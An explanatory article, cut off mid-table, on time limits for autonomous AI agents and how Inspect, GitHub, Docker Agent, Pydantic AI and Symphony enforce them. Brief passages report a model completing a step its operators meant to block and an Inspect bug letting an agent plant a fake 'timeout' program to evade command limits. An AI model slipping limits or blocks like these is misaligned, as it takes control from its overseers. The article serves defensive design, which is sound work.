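# Time limits on long-running AI agents: phase budgets, total budgets and what they prevent

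## What a time budget is and which clock it reads

A time budget limits how long an AI agent may work before a person or outside software steps in. It sets an amount of time and a rule for what happens when that time runs out, which might be to warn the agent, kill it, restart it from the beginning, or hand the unfinished work to somebody. Programmers have long put timeouts on ordinary software, and agent developers have adopted most of the same mechanisms. Unlike ordinary software, an agent chooses its own next step, so nobody can say in advance how many steps it will take or how long they will last.

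There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines one as an AI system equipped with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. A language model by itself only produces text. Software called the *harness* turns that text into action. It gives the model a task, runs the tool that the model's reply calls for, and passes back the result, and the model replies again. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* likewise describes the harness as a loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something interrupts it.

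A *run* is one agent's work on one task, from start to stop. The *supervisor* is the process outside the agent that tracks the time and can end the run. Many runs have named stages, or *phases*. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, describes an Anthropic harness for long sessions that separates planning, generation and evaluation, with a defined handoff from one agent to the next.

Suppose a company asks an agent to add a feature to its software overnight, and allows 15 minutes for planning, 60 for building, 30 for testing and 15 for reporting. The total of two hours looks plausible, but this example already includes much of what can go wrong with time budgets.

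### Why nobody is watching

Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked without interruption in interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand went past 45 minutes. By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described models whose actions may unfold "over hours, days, or even weeks" without anyone directing them.

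People stop watching because they can't reasonably approve thousands of actions one by one, and because handing over a two-hour job loses its appeal if someone has to sit through it. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. New users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions behind them. Claude itself classified complexity and involvement, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, though the direction is what one would expect.

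### Kinds of limit

A *phase limit* applies to a single phase, such as 60 minutes for building. A *total limit* applies to the whole run, including retries. Either can be soft or hard. At a *soft limit*, the supervisor warns the agent or a person and the work continues. For example, it might warn at minute 50 of building that ten minutes remain. At a *hard limit*, the supervisor stops the work whatever the agent does.

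A timeout does not always stop the work it limits. Temporal is a system for running long jobs that must survive crashes. When one of its timeouts expires, the server records the task as failed and may schedule a new attempt. The timeout does not stop the process doing the work, according to a reply in the user-forum thread *Activity don’t have retry and task is failed inside heartbeat period*. The server only refuses the result if it arrives late. This hardly matters for a program that resizes images, but it matters for an agent that keeps sending emails after its task has been recorded as failed, especially if a second copy has already started on the same task.

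Supervisors usually give a process a *grace period*, a short interval between the order to stop and the forced end, so that it can save its progress or undo half-made changes. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on clusters of machines, sends a stop signal, waits, and then kills whatever is still running. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* gives the default wait as 30 seconds. That is probably long enough for a program to close its files, but it may well be too short for an agent that has to call a model to write a note on its progress.

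The remaining kind is the *stall timeout*, a limit on how long an agent may show no activity. It is useful because hard limits have to exceed the longest legitimate run, so they can be slow to catch a crash. An older Temporal post describes a task that can take anything from five minutes to five hours. Its hard limit must be above five hours, and a crash in the first minute would go unnoticed until then. Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* recommends pairing the limit on each attempt with "heartbeats", signals that the working process sends at intervals, and with a maximum gap between them. In the running example, if an agent's machine crashes two minutes into building, the crash would go undetected for 58 minutes under the phase limit alone. A five-minute stall timeout would expose it at about minute seven.

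Activity is a poor measure of progress, however. An agent that runs the same failing test once a minute never counts as stalled, even if it is making no progress. Temporal advises designers to think about heartbeats by asking "How do you know you are making progress?", but that may be hard to answer for an agent working on an open-ended problem.

### The worst case

How long can a run last if every phase has a hard limit? Write *L* for the limit on a phase and *a* for the number of attempts the supervisor allows at it. One attempt lasts at most *L*, so the phase lasts at most *a* × *L*. Adding up the phases gives a ceiling:

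total time ≤ sum over phases of (*a* × *L*) + waiting + grace periods

Waiting here means the time between attempts and between phases, when nothing is running. With one attempt per phase, the example comes to 15 + 60 + 30 + 15 = 120 minutes. If each phase may have two attempts, it comes to 30 + 120 + 60 + 30 = 240 minutes, not counting any waiting or grace. A run can therefore take four hours with every phase within its limit. The longest possible run is one that succeeds, because a phase that uses up all its attempts without success normally ends the pipeline.

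Two attempts is modest compared with the Kubernetes default. According to Kubernetes' *Jobs*, a failed job is retried six times, with pauses that start at 10 seconds and double each time, up to a cap of six minutes. If each of the four phases ran as its own job under those defaults, with its phase limit applied to each attempt, seven full-length attempts at every phase would take 840 minutes. The pauses would add about 42 minutes and the grace periods up to 14 more, extending the two-hour job to nearly fifteen hours.

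Temporal's timer for a single attempt restarts on every retry, and its limit on all attempts together is infinite unless somebody sets one. The limit on how long a task can queue for a free machine is also infinite by default. Even with these defaults, Temporal stops retrying after ten years.

So phase limits alone do not keep a run short. A total limit does if it overrides retries, as a deadline on the whole job does in Kubernetes. With a total limit of 150 minutes, the run in the example would end at minute 150, plus one last grace period, however many attempts remained. Dividing the total sensibly among phases is a separate design problem.

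Two details of Kubernetes can make a total time limit fail without warning. Kubernetes uses the same name for a deadline on the job and a deadline on the individual program inside it, so an engineer who sets only the inner one can mistake a per-attempt limit for a total. The job's deadline also restarts from zero when someone suspends the job and later resumes it, so a run paused at minute 149 of 150 gets another 150 minutes.

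If testing fails and sends the work back to building, the formula should count that as another building attempt, even if the configuration doesn't label it a retry. The sum overestimates the time taken by phases that run in parallel. A soft limit alone doesn't bound how long a phase can run.

### Which clock

A 60-minute budget is ambiguous without a definition of how the minutes are counted. *Wall-clock time* is time as an ordinary clock shows it, including waiting. *Working time* is wall-clock time minus recognised waiting, such as waiting for an overloaded model server or for a person's approval. Suppose an agent starts building at 11 in the evening, works for ten minutes, and then asks a person to approve a change. The person answers at seven the next morning. The agent has used only ten minutes of working time, but a wall-clock budget would have run out at midnight while it waited for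 approval.

Working time is therefore the fairer measure of effort, but it does not determine when a run will end. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, maintains Inspect, a harness for testing models. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* warns that a test can run much longer than its working limit, partly because the software cannot detect everything that happens during a wait. The institute advises always setting a wall-clock limit as well. Its example allows ten minutes of working time, with 30 minutes of clock time as a backstop.

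Other limits don't measure time. A *token budget* caps the text a model may read or write, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A turn limit caps the number of times the harness calls the model for a reply. A cost limit caps spending, calculated by multiplying tokens by their prices. All three track the model's computation, so hours can pass without any of these counts changing. If the agent in the testing phase starts a program that never returns, the harness doesn't call the model again, and the token count, turn count and cost stay the same. UK AISI's Inspect checks token and cost limits whenever it calls the model, so it doesn't check them while a run is hung.

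Wall-clock time has the opposite weakness, since it is a poor measure of how much work the agents do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a research project in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel for 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. If the nine had split the hours equally and worked at the same time, the project would have lasted about 89 hours, a little under four days. The same wall-clock limit would have allowed ninety agents to work for that long, at about ten times the cost.

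| Measure | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | When the run ends | How many agents work, and how much they do, in that time |
| Working time | Time spent on the task itself | Hours of waiting |
| Tokens | Text the model processes | How long the commands it starts may run |
| Turns | How often the model chooses a next step | How long or how consequential each step is |
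| Money | The bill for the model | Elapsed time, and costs outside the price list |

Late turns use far more of a token budget than early ones because a model typically rereads the conversation so far at each turn. UK AISI lets testers remove this effect by counting only the tokens the model writes.

### What a limit is for

The most basic purpose of a time limit is to stop processes that have hung. UK AISI sets limits partly because models get stuck on tasks they have no realistic prospect of finishing, and because they start commands that take extremely long or never return. A timeout works even when nobody knows why a run has hung, which can be hard to find out. In an early version of Anthropic's service for long tasks, a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead machine all looked identical from outside. Timeouts also reduce the need for people to stop runs by hand. In a sample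 of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic attributed 17% to Claude being slow, hanging or excessive.

Time limits also cap cost. A money limit does this more precisely, but it depends on someone having entered the right prices. A wall-clock limit still restricts how long the company pays for a rented machine that sits idle.

A time limit can also limit exposure to an agent that misbehaves. OpenAI argues that persistence gives a long-running model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Less time should therefore mean fewer such actions, though it is unclear how many fewer. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, the model took an hour to complete a step that its operators had meant to block, and the building phase in the example allows the same amount of time. No useful budget is short enough to prevent harm that takes seconds, such as deleting a database.

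Lastly, a limit can require a human to step in before work continues. In Kubernetes, a job that passes its overall deadline fails permanently, and nothing restarts it until a person intervenes. This purpose conflicts with the first one, because it makes sense to retry automatically after a process hangs, but doing so after misbehaviour gives the agent another 60 minutes. The supervisor often cannot distinguish the two cases, so whoever sets the budget has to decide in advance whether it is worse to leave a hung process stopped or to restart a misbehaving agent. That decision matters at least as much as the number of minutes.

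A stop button differs from a time budget because it depends on a person. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate, intervene or use a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A person with such a button can respond to what the agent is doing as early as minute three, but someone has to be there and notice the problem. A 60-minute time budget needs no observer, but for the same reason it stops good and bad runs alike. Article 14 does not mention time limits, so a company that wants its overnight agent to stop while everyone is asleep has to add one itself.

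## Inspect: nested time limits in a government test harness

UK AISI publishes its harness, Inspect, as open-source software. A tester has the same problem as the company with the overnight agent, but on a larger scale. A single evaluation can contain more than a thousand runs, called *samples* in Inspect, and nobody will watch them all.

UK AISI illustrates its time limits with a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking puzzle in which the model must find a hidden string. The model works in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from other machines. Each run gets 15 minutes of wall-clock time, and each shell command gets three minutes. These numbers are only examples. The institute has separately studied how large a budget agents can use.

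### Three minutes inside fifteen

Suppose the model starts a program that never returns two minutes into a run. With only the 15-minute limit, Inspect would wait for that program until the run ended, wasting the last 13 minutes. The three-minute limit stops the command at minute five. The model receives a timeout as the result of its command and has ten minutes left to try something else. Since June 2026, it also gets anything the command printed before the timeout, according to UK AISI's *Changelog*.

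The inner limit caps the time a model loses to one hung command, but it doesn't stop the model from repeating the mistake. Five hung commands in a row would still use up the whole 15 minutes. The outer limit also overrides the inner one, so a command that starts at minute 13 gets two minutes instead of three.

Killing a process from outside a sandbox does not necessarily kill the program it started inside. In April 2026 Inspect began to enforce these command timeouts within Docker sandboxes, using a standard utility called `timeout`. Until a fix in September, an agent could plant its own program under that name, and Inspect might run it with elevated privileges. Such a program could presumably also have ignored the three-minute limit. The 15-minute limit would still have applied, because it runs outside the sandbox.

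Inspect could also hang after killing a command. It waited for confirmation that the process had ended, and under heavy load it sometimes missed that confirmation and waited forever. In June 2026, UK AISI fixed this by putting a time limit on the wait.

A tester can cap the time for each attempt at a request to the model. If an attempt exceeds the cap, Inspect tries again. Since September 2026, Inspect has also had a stall timeout for streamed replies, which abandons a reply that has stopped arriving without waiting for the whole attempt to time out.

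### What happens at minute 15

When the 15 minutes are up, Inspect ends the run without reporting an error and scores whatever output the agent has produced, nearly always as incorrect. The model gets no final turn to guess. In this example the scorer looks for the hidden string, so a run can still succeed if the model wrote the string just before time ran out.

This is probably the right default for a test. If expired runs counted as errors and the tester left errors out of the results, a model that often got stuck would look better than it is. The drawback is that "incorrect" covers both a model that was nowhere near the answer and one that was a minute away from it. Since August 2026 the log has recorded the limits that applied to each run and, if a limit stopped the run, the reason. The limits don't cover scoring, so a slow scorer can keep a run going past minute 15.

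The limit may not take effect at exactly 15 minutes, either. Inspect handles many runs in one program by switching between them. The code for one run continues until it has to wait for something, such as a reply from the model, and then Inspect can switch to another. The points where it can switch are called *yield points* and are marked in Python with `await`.

A time limit works through these yield points, in roughly four steps:

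1. Inspect sets a deadline when it enters the code that the limit covers.
2. Once the deadline has passed, the program marks that code as cancelled.
3. The code receives the cancellation at its next yield point, or straight away if it is already waiting at one.
4. The code exits, and Inspect reports that the run exceeded its limit.

According to *inspect_ai.util*, UK AISI's reference page for these functions, the error appears where the tester opened the time limit, not at the slow operation that used up the time. A tester who only handles errors around the call to the model will therefore miss it.

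The delay is usually negligible, because an agent spends most of its time waiting for a model or a command. It becomes a problem when a tool or the harness computes for a long time without yielding. If a tester's own tool starts a four-minute calculation at minute 14 and never yields, neither that run nor any other in the same program can stop before minute 18. An earlier version of Inspect caused smaller stalls across the whole program by repeatedly formatting the same error report, until UK AISI fixed this in July 2026. The time limit is therefore a hard limit for the model, but enforcing it still depends on the harness's own code yielding.

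It can also be difficult to tell afterwards why a run stopped. Until May 2026, if the clean-up code crashed after the deadline, Inspect reported the time limit and hid the crash. Until the September release, a request to one of xAI's Grok models that was interrupted by the time limit could fail as an unexplained cancellation. Since that release, Inspect has also recorded an error when a run is interrupted by a cancellation it did not issue. Previously, it scored such runs as if the agent had finished.

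### How Inspect counts working time

Inspect has also had a working limit since February 2025, and it treats a run as waiting in any of these situations:

- The run is queuing for a model connection or another shared resource.
- A model request has failed, and Inspect is retrying it or pausing before the retry.
- A request is waiting to go out as part of a batch.
- A person or another model is reviewing a tool call.
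- A person has yet to answer a question.
- An operator has paused the run's calls to the model.
- The tester's code has marked the time as waiting.

This gets more complicated when several agents share a run, because one can work while another waits. Inspect's current rule amounts to:

working time = clock time − time in which at least one wait is open and no recognised work is under way

Recognised work means a model request, a sandbox command or a tool call. Suppose that in a 45-minute run, one agent waits for approval from minute 10 to minute 30, and another from minute 20 to minute 40. Together the waits cover 30 minutes, which leaves 15 minutes of working time. If a third agent runs tests from minute 32 to minute 38, those six minutes count as work, and working time rises to 21 minutes.

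Both parts of this rule are recent. On 15 October 2026, UK AISI changed the calculation so that overlapping waits count only once. Adding the two waits would have given 40 minutes of waiting and only five minutes of work, and with more agents the calculated working time could have been negative. Six days later, UK AISI began counting work done while another agent waits toward the time limit. Its reference page still describes the older rule, under which the third agent's tests would not have counted.

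Inspect can still undercount working time. Some agents have their own harness inside the sandbox and use Inspect only to reach the model. Inspect can't detect when the commands these agents run themselves are in progress, and it can't detect background processes either. Such work goes uncounted only while the run is waiting, because all other clock time counts as working time. For example, an agent could start a password-guessing program in the background and then ask for permission to read a file. Even if the agent didn't intend it, the program could keep guessing until the reviewer replied, and none of that time would count.

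Inspect can also overcount working time. With some providers, including Azure AI and SageMaker, it cannot separate a successful request from failed attempts that the provider's client software retried internally, so it counts the time spent on both. Two models with the same ten-minute working limit may therefore get different amounts of useful time, depending on which provider serves them.

Inspect also enforces the working limit less strictly than the clock limit. It has no timer for working time, probably because every wait moves the deadline and so a timer can't be set in advance. Instead, it checks the total from time to time, such as when it calls the model and after each stage of the test. In August 2025 UK AISI extended enforcement to long model calls and sandbox commands, but in October it stopped checking while a model was generating a reply. If the agent calls the model nine minutes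 into a ten-minute limit and the reply takes four minutes, the run goes three minutes over.

### Waiting 25 minutes for approval

Because of these gaps, UK AISI's example pairs a limit of ten working minutes with a limit of 30 minutes on the clock. If an agent works for four minutes and then waits 25 minutes for a reviewer to approve a command, the approval arrives at minute 29.

The agent has used only four of its ten working minutes, but the clock limit leaves it one more minute. If the approved command needs three minutes, Inspect stops it a third of the way through and scores the run. Other settings would have led to different results:

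| Limits on the run | Situation when the answer comes | Latest end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes on the clock | The run ended 14 minutes ago | Minute 15 |
| 10 minutes of work | Six minutes of work remain | About minute 35, later if there are more waits |
| 10 minutes of work and 30 on the clock | One minute on the clock remains | Minute 30 |

More generally, if the waits add up to *d* minutes, the agent can do at most min(10, 30 − *d*) minutes of counted work. The first 20 minutes of waiting don't reduce this limit, but each minute after that reduces it by one minute.

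A reviewer who reads carefully for 25 minutes may push a run past its clock limit when a hasty review would have let it finish. Testers who notice this have a reason to drop the approval step or raise the clock limit. Raising the limit seems better to me than dropping the review, but it makes the limit a weaker backstop. If the reviewer might not answer until morning, the clock limit has to be about ten hours, and a hang that the working limit misses could then last that long too.

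Automated reviewers have a similar effect. While a monitor or a model that approves tool calls is running, Inspect suspends the cost, token, turn and working limits, but the time limit keeps counting. A monitor that takes ten seconds on each of 60 tool calls uses ten of the 30 minutes. An operator who pauses a run to investigate something suspicious also uses up its clock time.

Since August 2026, operators have been able to change the time limit of a run in progress. If a reviewer turns up at minute 29, an operator could extend the limit, as long as somebody notices in time. The log records who made the change, when, and the reason if the operator gives one. That month Inspect also began to show when a run is waiting for approval, and for which tool. Before then such a run looked idle, so an operator could easily have mistaken it for a hung one and cancelled it.

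### Building phase limits

A tester can also put a time limit around any block of code, and this is how to build phase limits in Inspect. Take the overnight coding job again, with a total limit of 150 minutes in the task's settings and 60 minutes for building. The building phase might look like this, where `build` and `report` stand for the tester's own functions:

```python
with apply_limits([time_limit(60 * 60)], catch_errors=True) as building:
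    await build()
if building.limit_error:
    await report("Building ran out of time")
```

If building takes more than an hour, Inspect cancels it and the code moves on to the report. The total limit keeps counting throughout. If the total limit runs out during building, this code does not catch the error it raises, and the run ends without a report. That is the correct behaviour for a total limit, but a tester who wants a report every time has to reserve time for it.

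Message limits don't nest in the same way. Inspect checks only the innermost one, so a looser limit on a phase can override a stricter one on the run. When tool calls run in parallel, Python can bundle their errors into one group. Until 28 October 2026, such a group could hide that one of the calls had hit a limit.

Code can also check how much time remains. A tester can use this to build a soft limit, for instance by adding a warning to the conversation when less than five minutes are left. But the standard function only reports limits on the whole run. If planning took 15 minutes and building has been going for 58, the function would return 77 minutes, although the building phase has only two left. To warn the agent before a phase ends, the code has to read the remaining time from that phase's own limit.

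### Which agent or run a limit ends

Testers can attach limits to a helper agent, such as one that searches the web for the main agent. The effect of reaching a limit depends on how the helper was started. If the helper runs as a stage of the test, the whole run ends. If the tester's code runs it directly, that code receives an error and can handle it. If the main agent uses the helper as a tool, the main agent's model receives a message about the limit and the run continues.

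In that last case, Inspect gives the helper a fresh copy of the limit on every call. A helper with a ten-minute limit can work for 50 minutes if the main agent calls it five times. Retries multiply a limit in the same way, except that here the model's calls determine the number of attempts.

Agents that run their own harness inside the sandbox have caused particular problems. In August 2026 UK AISI fixed a bug that kept Inspect from properly signalling when these agents hit message, token or cost limits. The 31 October release fixed another bug, which ended the entire run when one of these agents reached its own limit. Now only that agent stops. The changelog does not give the number of affected results, but some runs in older logs may have ended early because of a single agent's limit.

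Resuming a run also caused problems, similar to those with suspended jobs in Kubernetes. In June 2026 Inspect became able to save a run's progress and continue after a crash, but until 30 August a resumed run got its full time and working budgets again. A run with a 15-minute limit that crashed at minute 14 could therefore work for 29 minutes in total, and longer if it crashed again.

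## GitHub Agentic Workflows and Docker Agent: one limit for a whole run

Most companies that leave an agent working overnight are not testing it, so they don't need Inspect's scoring. They may only want one time limit for the whole run. GitHub, which hosts software projects, and Docker, which makes tools for running programs in isolated containers, both offer one. GitHub's limit counts elapsed time, while Docker's counts only the time spent working.

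### GitHub's 20-minute default

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a developer describe a task in plain text, such as writing a daily status report on a project, and hand it to an agent like Copilot, Claude Code or Codex. According to GitHub's *gh-aw*, the tool turns each description into an ordinary workflow for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. A workflow consists of jobs, which can run on different machines, and each job consists of steps. The agent works in one step of one job.

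The setting `timeout-minutes` limits the agent's wall-clock time. It is 20 minutes unless the developer changes it. GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* recommends values based on how long a project takes to build, which means turning its source code into a working program:

| Type of project | Typical build time | Recommended limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small (scripts, documentation) | Under 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
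| Medium (Go, Python, Node) | 2–10 minutes | 30–60 minutes |
| Large (C++, Rust, Java) | 10–30 minutes | 60–120 minutes |
| Very large (distributed systems, full test pipelines) | Over 30 minutes | 120–360 minutes |

GitHub gives no measurements to support these values, so they are best treated as rules of thumb. In a large project with a 30-minute build, even the higher recommendation leaves time for only four builds, which seems tight for an agent that fixes bugs by trial and error. The values also don't depend on the task, so correcting a typo in a C++ project gets as much time as rewriting half the code.

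A separate limit applies to each tool call. For Claude the default is 60 seconds, so a ten-minute build would fail after one minute, even if the agent had two hours, unless the developer also raised the per-call limit. GitHub's example for a C++ project allows 30 minutes for the agent and five for each call. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about Codex. The sandbox page gives a default of 120 seconds, while GitHub's *Tools* gives 60 and says the limit covers calls to external tool servers but not shell commands. If *Tools* is right, a shell command that hangs under Codex could use up the rest of the agent's 20 minutes.

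GitHub suggests building the project in an earlier job so the agent can use its minutes for analysis. This is sensible, but it puts the build time outside the agent's limit. The sandbox page describes `timeout-minutes` as a limit on the agent's whole job. GitHub's *Frontmatter*, which appears to be newer, applies it only to the step in which the agent works and gives the surrounding job 60 minutes. It also gives ten minutes to a job that scans the agent's output for threats. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, jobs that the developer adds and jobs that publish the results each get 360 minutes by default.

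A workflow with one build job, the agent's job, the scan and one publishing job could therefore last 360 + 60 + 10 + 360 = 790 minutes, or more than 13 hours, even with the agent limited to 20 minutes. Few workflows would come near that, but the 20-minute limit does not determine when the workflow ends. GitHub limits the whole workflow to 35 days, including time spent waiting and on approvals.

GitHub's *Ephemerals* describes `stop-after` as a setting that stops triggering a workflow after a deadline. It doesn't limit the total time of a run, so an agent that starts just before the deadline can carry on past it.

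GitHub warns the agent when it has used 80, 90, 95 and 99% of its spending budget. Those warnings don't track time, so an agent waiting for slow tests can reach minute 20 without receiving one.

### Docker Agent's working time

Docker Agent runs one or more agents from a configuration file. Its `max_time` setting, described in Docker's *Budget*, limits the total time that the agents spend in their turns, excluding idle time between turns. Docker excludes idle time because a session stays open while a person reads and types. If a two-minute `max_time` included idle time, someone who took a ten-minute coffee break would return to find the budget used up, although the agent had done nothing.

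The count continues across all the messages in a session and starts from zero in a new one. Helper agents share the main agent's budget. Docker does this because separate budgets would let a run get more time by starting more helpers, as can happen in Inspect when an agent uses a helper as a tool. If Docker literally adds up each agent's time, three agents working in parallel for five minutes use 15 minutes of the budget, while Inspect would count five minutes of working time.

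Docker checks the limit only between turns, which is the main weakness. Suppose `max_time` is 15 minutes and, after 14 minutes of work, an agent starts a test suite that takes 40 minutes. The suite runs to its end, and the session stops after 54 minutes of work. Docker recommends setting limits with some headroom, which allows for slow commands, but if a command never finishes, the limit never takes effect.

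`max_time` is therefore a poor choice for the only limit on an overnight run. Docker's example for an unattended job gives an agent 15 minutes and shell access, so the agent could easily start a command that hangs. That job also needs a wall-clock limit enforced from outside Docker Agent.

Docker Agent's on-screen budget turns amber and then red before the limit takes effect. When the limit takes effect, Docker Agent writes a message that names the setting and the amount used. It records the stop separately from normal completion and does not offer to continue.

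### Ten minutes of work and an hour of pauses

Suppose an agent works in five two-minute stretches, with a 15-minute pause after each of the first four while a person reads the result and replies. The work takes 10 minutes and the pauses take 60, so the session lasts 70 minutes. Both tools have a 20-minute limit.

If all this happened within one GitHub job, the agent would work from minute 0 to 2 and from minute 17 to 19. The limit would expire at minute 20, during the second pause, after four minutes of work. With Docker Agent, the agent would finish all five stretches with ten minutes of the budget left.

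Long pauses within a GitHub job are unusual, because the tool is not designed for conversation. They can happen, though. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes an option that lets people leave comments for an agent while it works, and an agent that waits for such a comment uses up its minutes. More often, each reply would start a new workflow:

| Arrangement | Work completed | Work time available |
|---|---|---|
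| One GitHub job | 4 of 10 minutes | At most 20 minutes, less any pauses |
| Five GitHub workflows, one per stretch | All 10 minutes | Up to 100 minutes |
| One Docker session | All 10 minutes | 20 minutes, plus any overrun of the last turn |

With five workflows, the agent gets a new 20-minute budget each time a person replies, so the person can keep extending the run, perhaps without noticing. Docker Agent prevents this by carrying its budget over from one message to the next.

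Docker's method suits interactive work, where a person may step away from the keyboard. In an unattended run, a long idle period probably means that something has gone wrong, so a limit on total elapsed time is the better default.

### When there is no total limit

Some frameworks, such as the Python agent library Pydantic AI, have no setting of either kind. Pydantic's *Timeouts* lists separate limits for model requests, tool calls and connections to tool servers, among others, and states that none of them bounds the clock time of a whole run. The library can also cap a run's requests, tool calls, tokens or cost, but these caps don't measure time.

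When Pydantic AI sets up the connection to a model provider itself, it allows ten minutes per request by default. An agent that made 50 requests of nine minutes each would run for seven and a half hours without exceeding that limit. To prevent this, a developer has to put a timer around the whole run, for example:

```python
async with asyncio.timeout(20 * 60):
    result = await agent.run("Fix the failing test")
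```

Docker Agent has no limit by default either. Of the three, only GitHub's tool will stop an agent whose developer set no time limit. In *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows*, Amazon's cloud business AWS rates the risk of leaving out such timeouts as high.

A timeout in Pydantic AI may also leave work running. If a tool is an ordinary Python function, the library stops waiting at the deadline and reports a timeout to the model, but the function continues in the background until it finishes. The model may then call the tool again while the first call is still running, as can happen with Temporal's retries.

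### The ten seconds after the limit

GitHub signals a process to stop before killing it. GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference* describes the sequence for a cancelled workflow. It probably applies to an expired time limit too, because GitHub normally cancels a job that reaches a limit. If cancellation begins at minute 20, it proceeds roughly like this:

1. The server checks the conditions on each running job. A job with the condition `always()` continues, and the server orders the machines running the other jobs to cancel them.
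2. The machine sends an interrupt to the process that started the current step. This is the signal that pressing Ctrl+C sends in a terminal.
3. If that process is still running after 7.5 seconds, the machine sends it a termination signal.
4. After another 2.5 seconds, the machine kills the process and the whole tree of processes under it.
5. After five minutes, the server forcibly ends any cancelled job or step that is still running.

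The grace period is therefore ten seconds, a third of the Kubernetes default. The agent may not get to use it, because the two signals go only to the step's top-level process, which is often a shell. According to *github actions signal handling demo*, a program started by the shell receives neither signal and cannot clean up before it is killed.

*Terraform under AzureCLI@2 never sees your cancel* reports tests of the same problem on Azure Pipelines, a similar service from Microsoft with the same default intervals. Terraform, a program that sets up cloud servers, holds a lock while it works so that nobody else can change the same servers. In one common configuration, Azure killed Terraform before any signal reached it, and the lock stayed in place. Someone then has to remove it before the next change.

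GitHub deletes a hosted virtual machine when its job finishes, according to *Using GitHub-hosted runners*, so edits and log files that exist only there are lost. People often need those logs to find out why the job ran out of time. *Upload artifacts on execution timeout* describes a similar case at GitLab, a competitor of GitHub. A customer wanted to inspect the files from a job that hit its four-hour time limit, but GitLab had never uploaded them because the upload had to fit within the same four hours.

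Because GitHub limits the step and the job separately, a later step can save the logs after the agent's step ends. If the agent's step ends at minute 20 and its job can last 60 minutes, the later step has most of the remaining 40. The developer has to give that step the condition `always()`, because by default a step runs only if the previous one succeeded. Putting the same condition on the agent's own job would be a mistake, since it would exempt the agent from cancellation.

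According to GitHub's *Common Issues*, GitHub marks a workflow as timed out if a job exceeds its time limit. But if Copilot reaches the limit on how many times it may continue on its own, the workflow counts as a success even though the task is incomplete, so a company that only checks for failures in the morning will miss it.

### What a killed process leaves behind

Even a successful kill ends only the processes it reaches. Several things can remain:

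- Child processes outside the tree. A program can detach itself from the process that started it. On a hosted machine it ends when GitHub deletes the machine, but on a company's own machine it can continue indefinitely.
- Jobs on other machines. An agent may have started a training job in the cloud or given a task to another agent, and these have their own time limits, if any. For instance, GitHub ends a stuck Copilot session on Actions after an hour, whatever limit applied to the agent that requested it.
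- Commits and messages. If the agent pushed faulty code at minute 19, the code is still there at minute 21, and colleagues may have copied it. Nobody can reliably recall an email.
- Half-finished changes to data. If an agent is renaming a field in 1,000 customer records and dies after 600, neither the old nor the new version of the company's software may be able to read them all.

A job may keep running after the supervisor's display shows that it has stopped. alexrp (2025), in *bug*, reported that Codeberg, a code-hosting site, marked a job as failed for exceeding its time limit while the job kept running on its machine. In *CI or CD process does not receive SIGTERM on termination*, a GitLab user described a process that continued after the web page showed it as cancelled. These are individual reports, and the Codeberg one has since been closed, but they are a reason to check the machine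 as well as the status page.

### Making a sudden stop less harmful

The simplest precaution is to save progress somewhere else at regular intervals. If an agent pushes its work to a separate branch every ten minutes, killing it loses at most ten minutes of work, and the main version of the code stays untouched. Logs can be saved the same way. In *Collect artifacts when timeout*, dyrock asked how to recover files after a timeout on Buildkite, a similar service, and was told to upload each file as soon as the script had written it.

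Checkpoints preserve mistakes along with progress. GitHub Agentic Workflows can also keep an agent's memory between runs, so a new run may start with a bad plan from the one that was just killed. At OpenAI in 2026, shared state outlived individual runs. If the agent may have misbehaved in the first run, somebody should inspect the checkpoint before resuming from it.

It also helps if every step can safely run twice. If an agent told to "create an issue about the failing test" stops just after doing so and starts again, it creates a second issue. The instruction "make sure there is an issue about the failing test" avoids the duplicate. GitHub offers an option that drops new issues with duplicate titles. Similarly, setting a balance to $110 is safe to repeat, but repeating a $10 addition adds the money twice. A database transaction solves the related problem of the 600 renamed records, because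 either all of the changes take effect or none do.

GitHub also separates an agent's requests from their execution. The agent can read the project but can't change it on GitHub. It queues requests, such as creating an issue or proposing a code change, and separate jobs carry them out. Killing the agent at minute 20 therefore can't interrupt publishing. A publishing job can still fail partway, and GitHub does not undo operations that have already succeeded.

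Work that an agent starts on other machines needs its own limits. By default, GitHub allows an agent to assign only one task to another agent, because if three agents each started three more, and those did the same, their number would soon grow out of control. Each agent would also be timed separately, so no single time limit would cover them all. If a company's agents start cloud jobs, the supervisor could record each job's identifier as it begins, then cancel those jobs too when the agent's time runs out.

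## Pipeline orchestrators: deadlines for each phase, stall detection and warnings

With only one limit on the whole run, an agent could spend the entire two hours planning. To prevent this, a developer can set a separate deadline for each phase and have an *orchestrator* enforce it. An orchestrator is a program that supervises many runs at once. It starts agents, moves their work from one phase to the next, and restarts the ones that fail.

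### OpenAI's Symphony

OpenAI's engineers built an orchestrator called Symphony because most of them could comfortably manage only three to five sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at once (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026, *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*). Symphony reads tasks from Linear, a project-management tool, and gives each open task its own agent and folder. OpenAI published the design as a written specification, so developers who build their own versions can change all the times below.

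In Symphony, a turn lasts from one instruction until Codex finishes responding to it, and it can include many commands.

| Limit | Default | Result when it is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Reply from Codex at start-up | 5 seconds | The attempt fails and Symphony retries |
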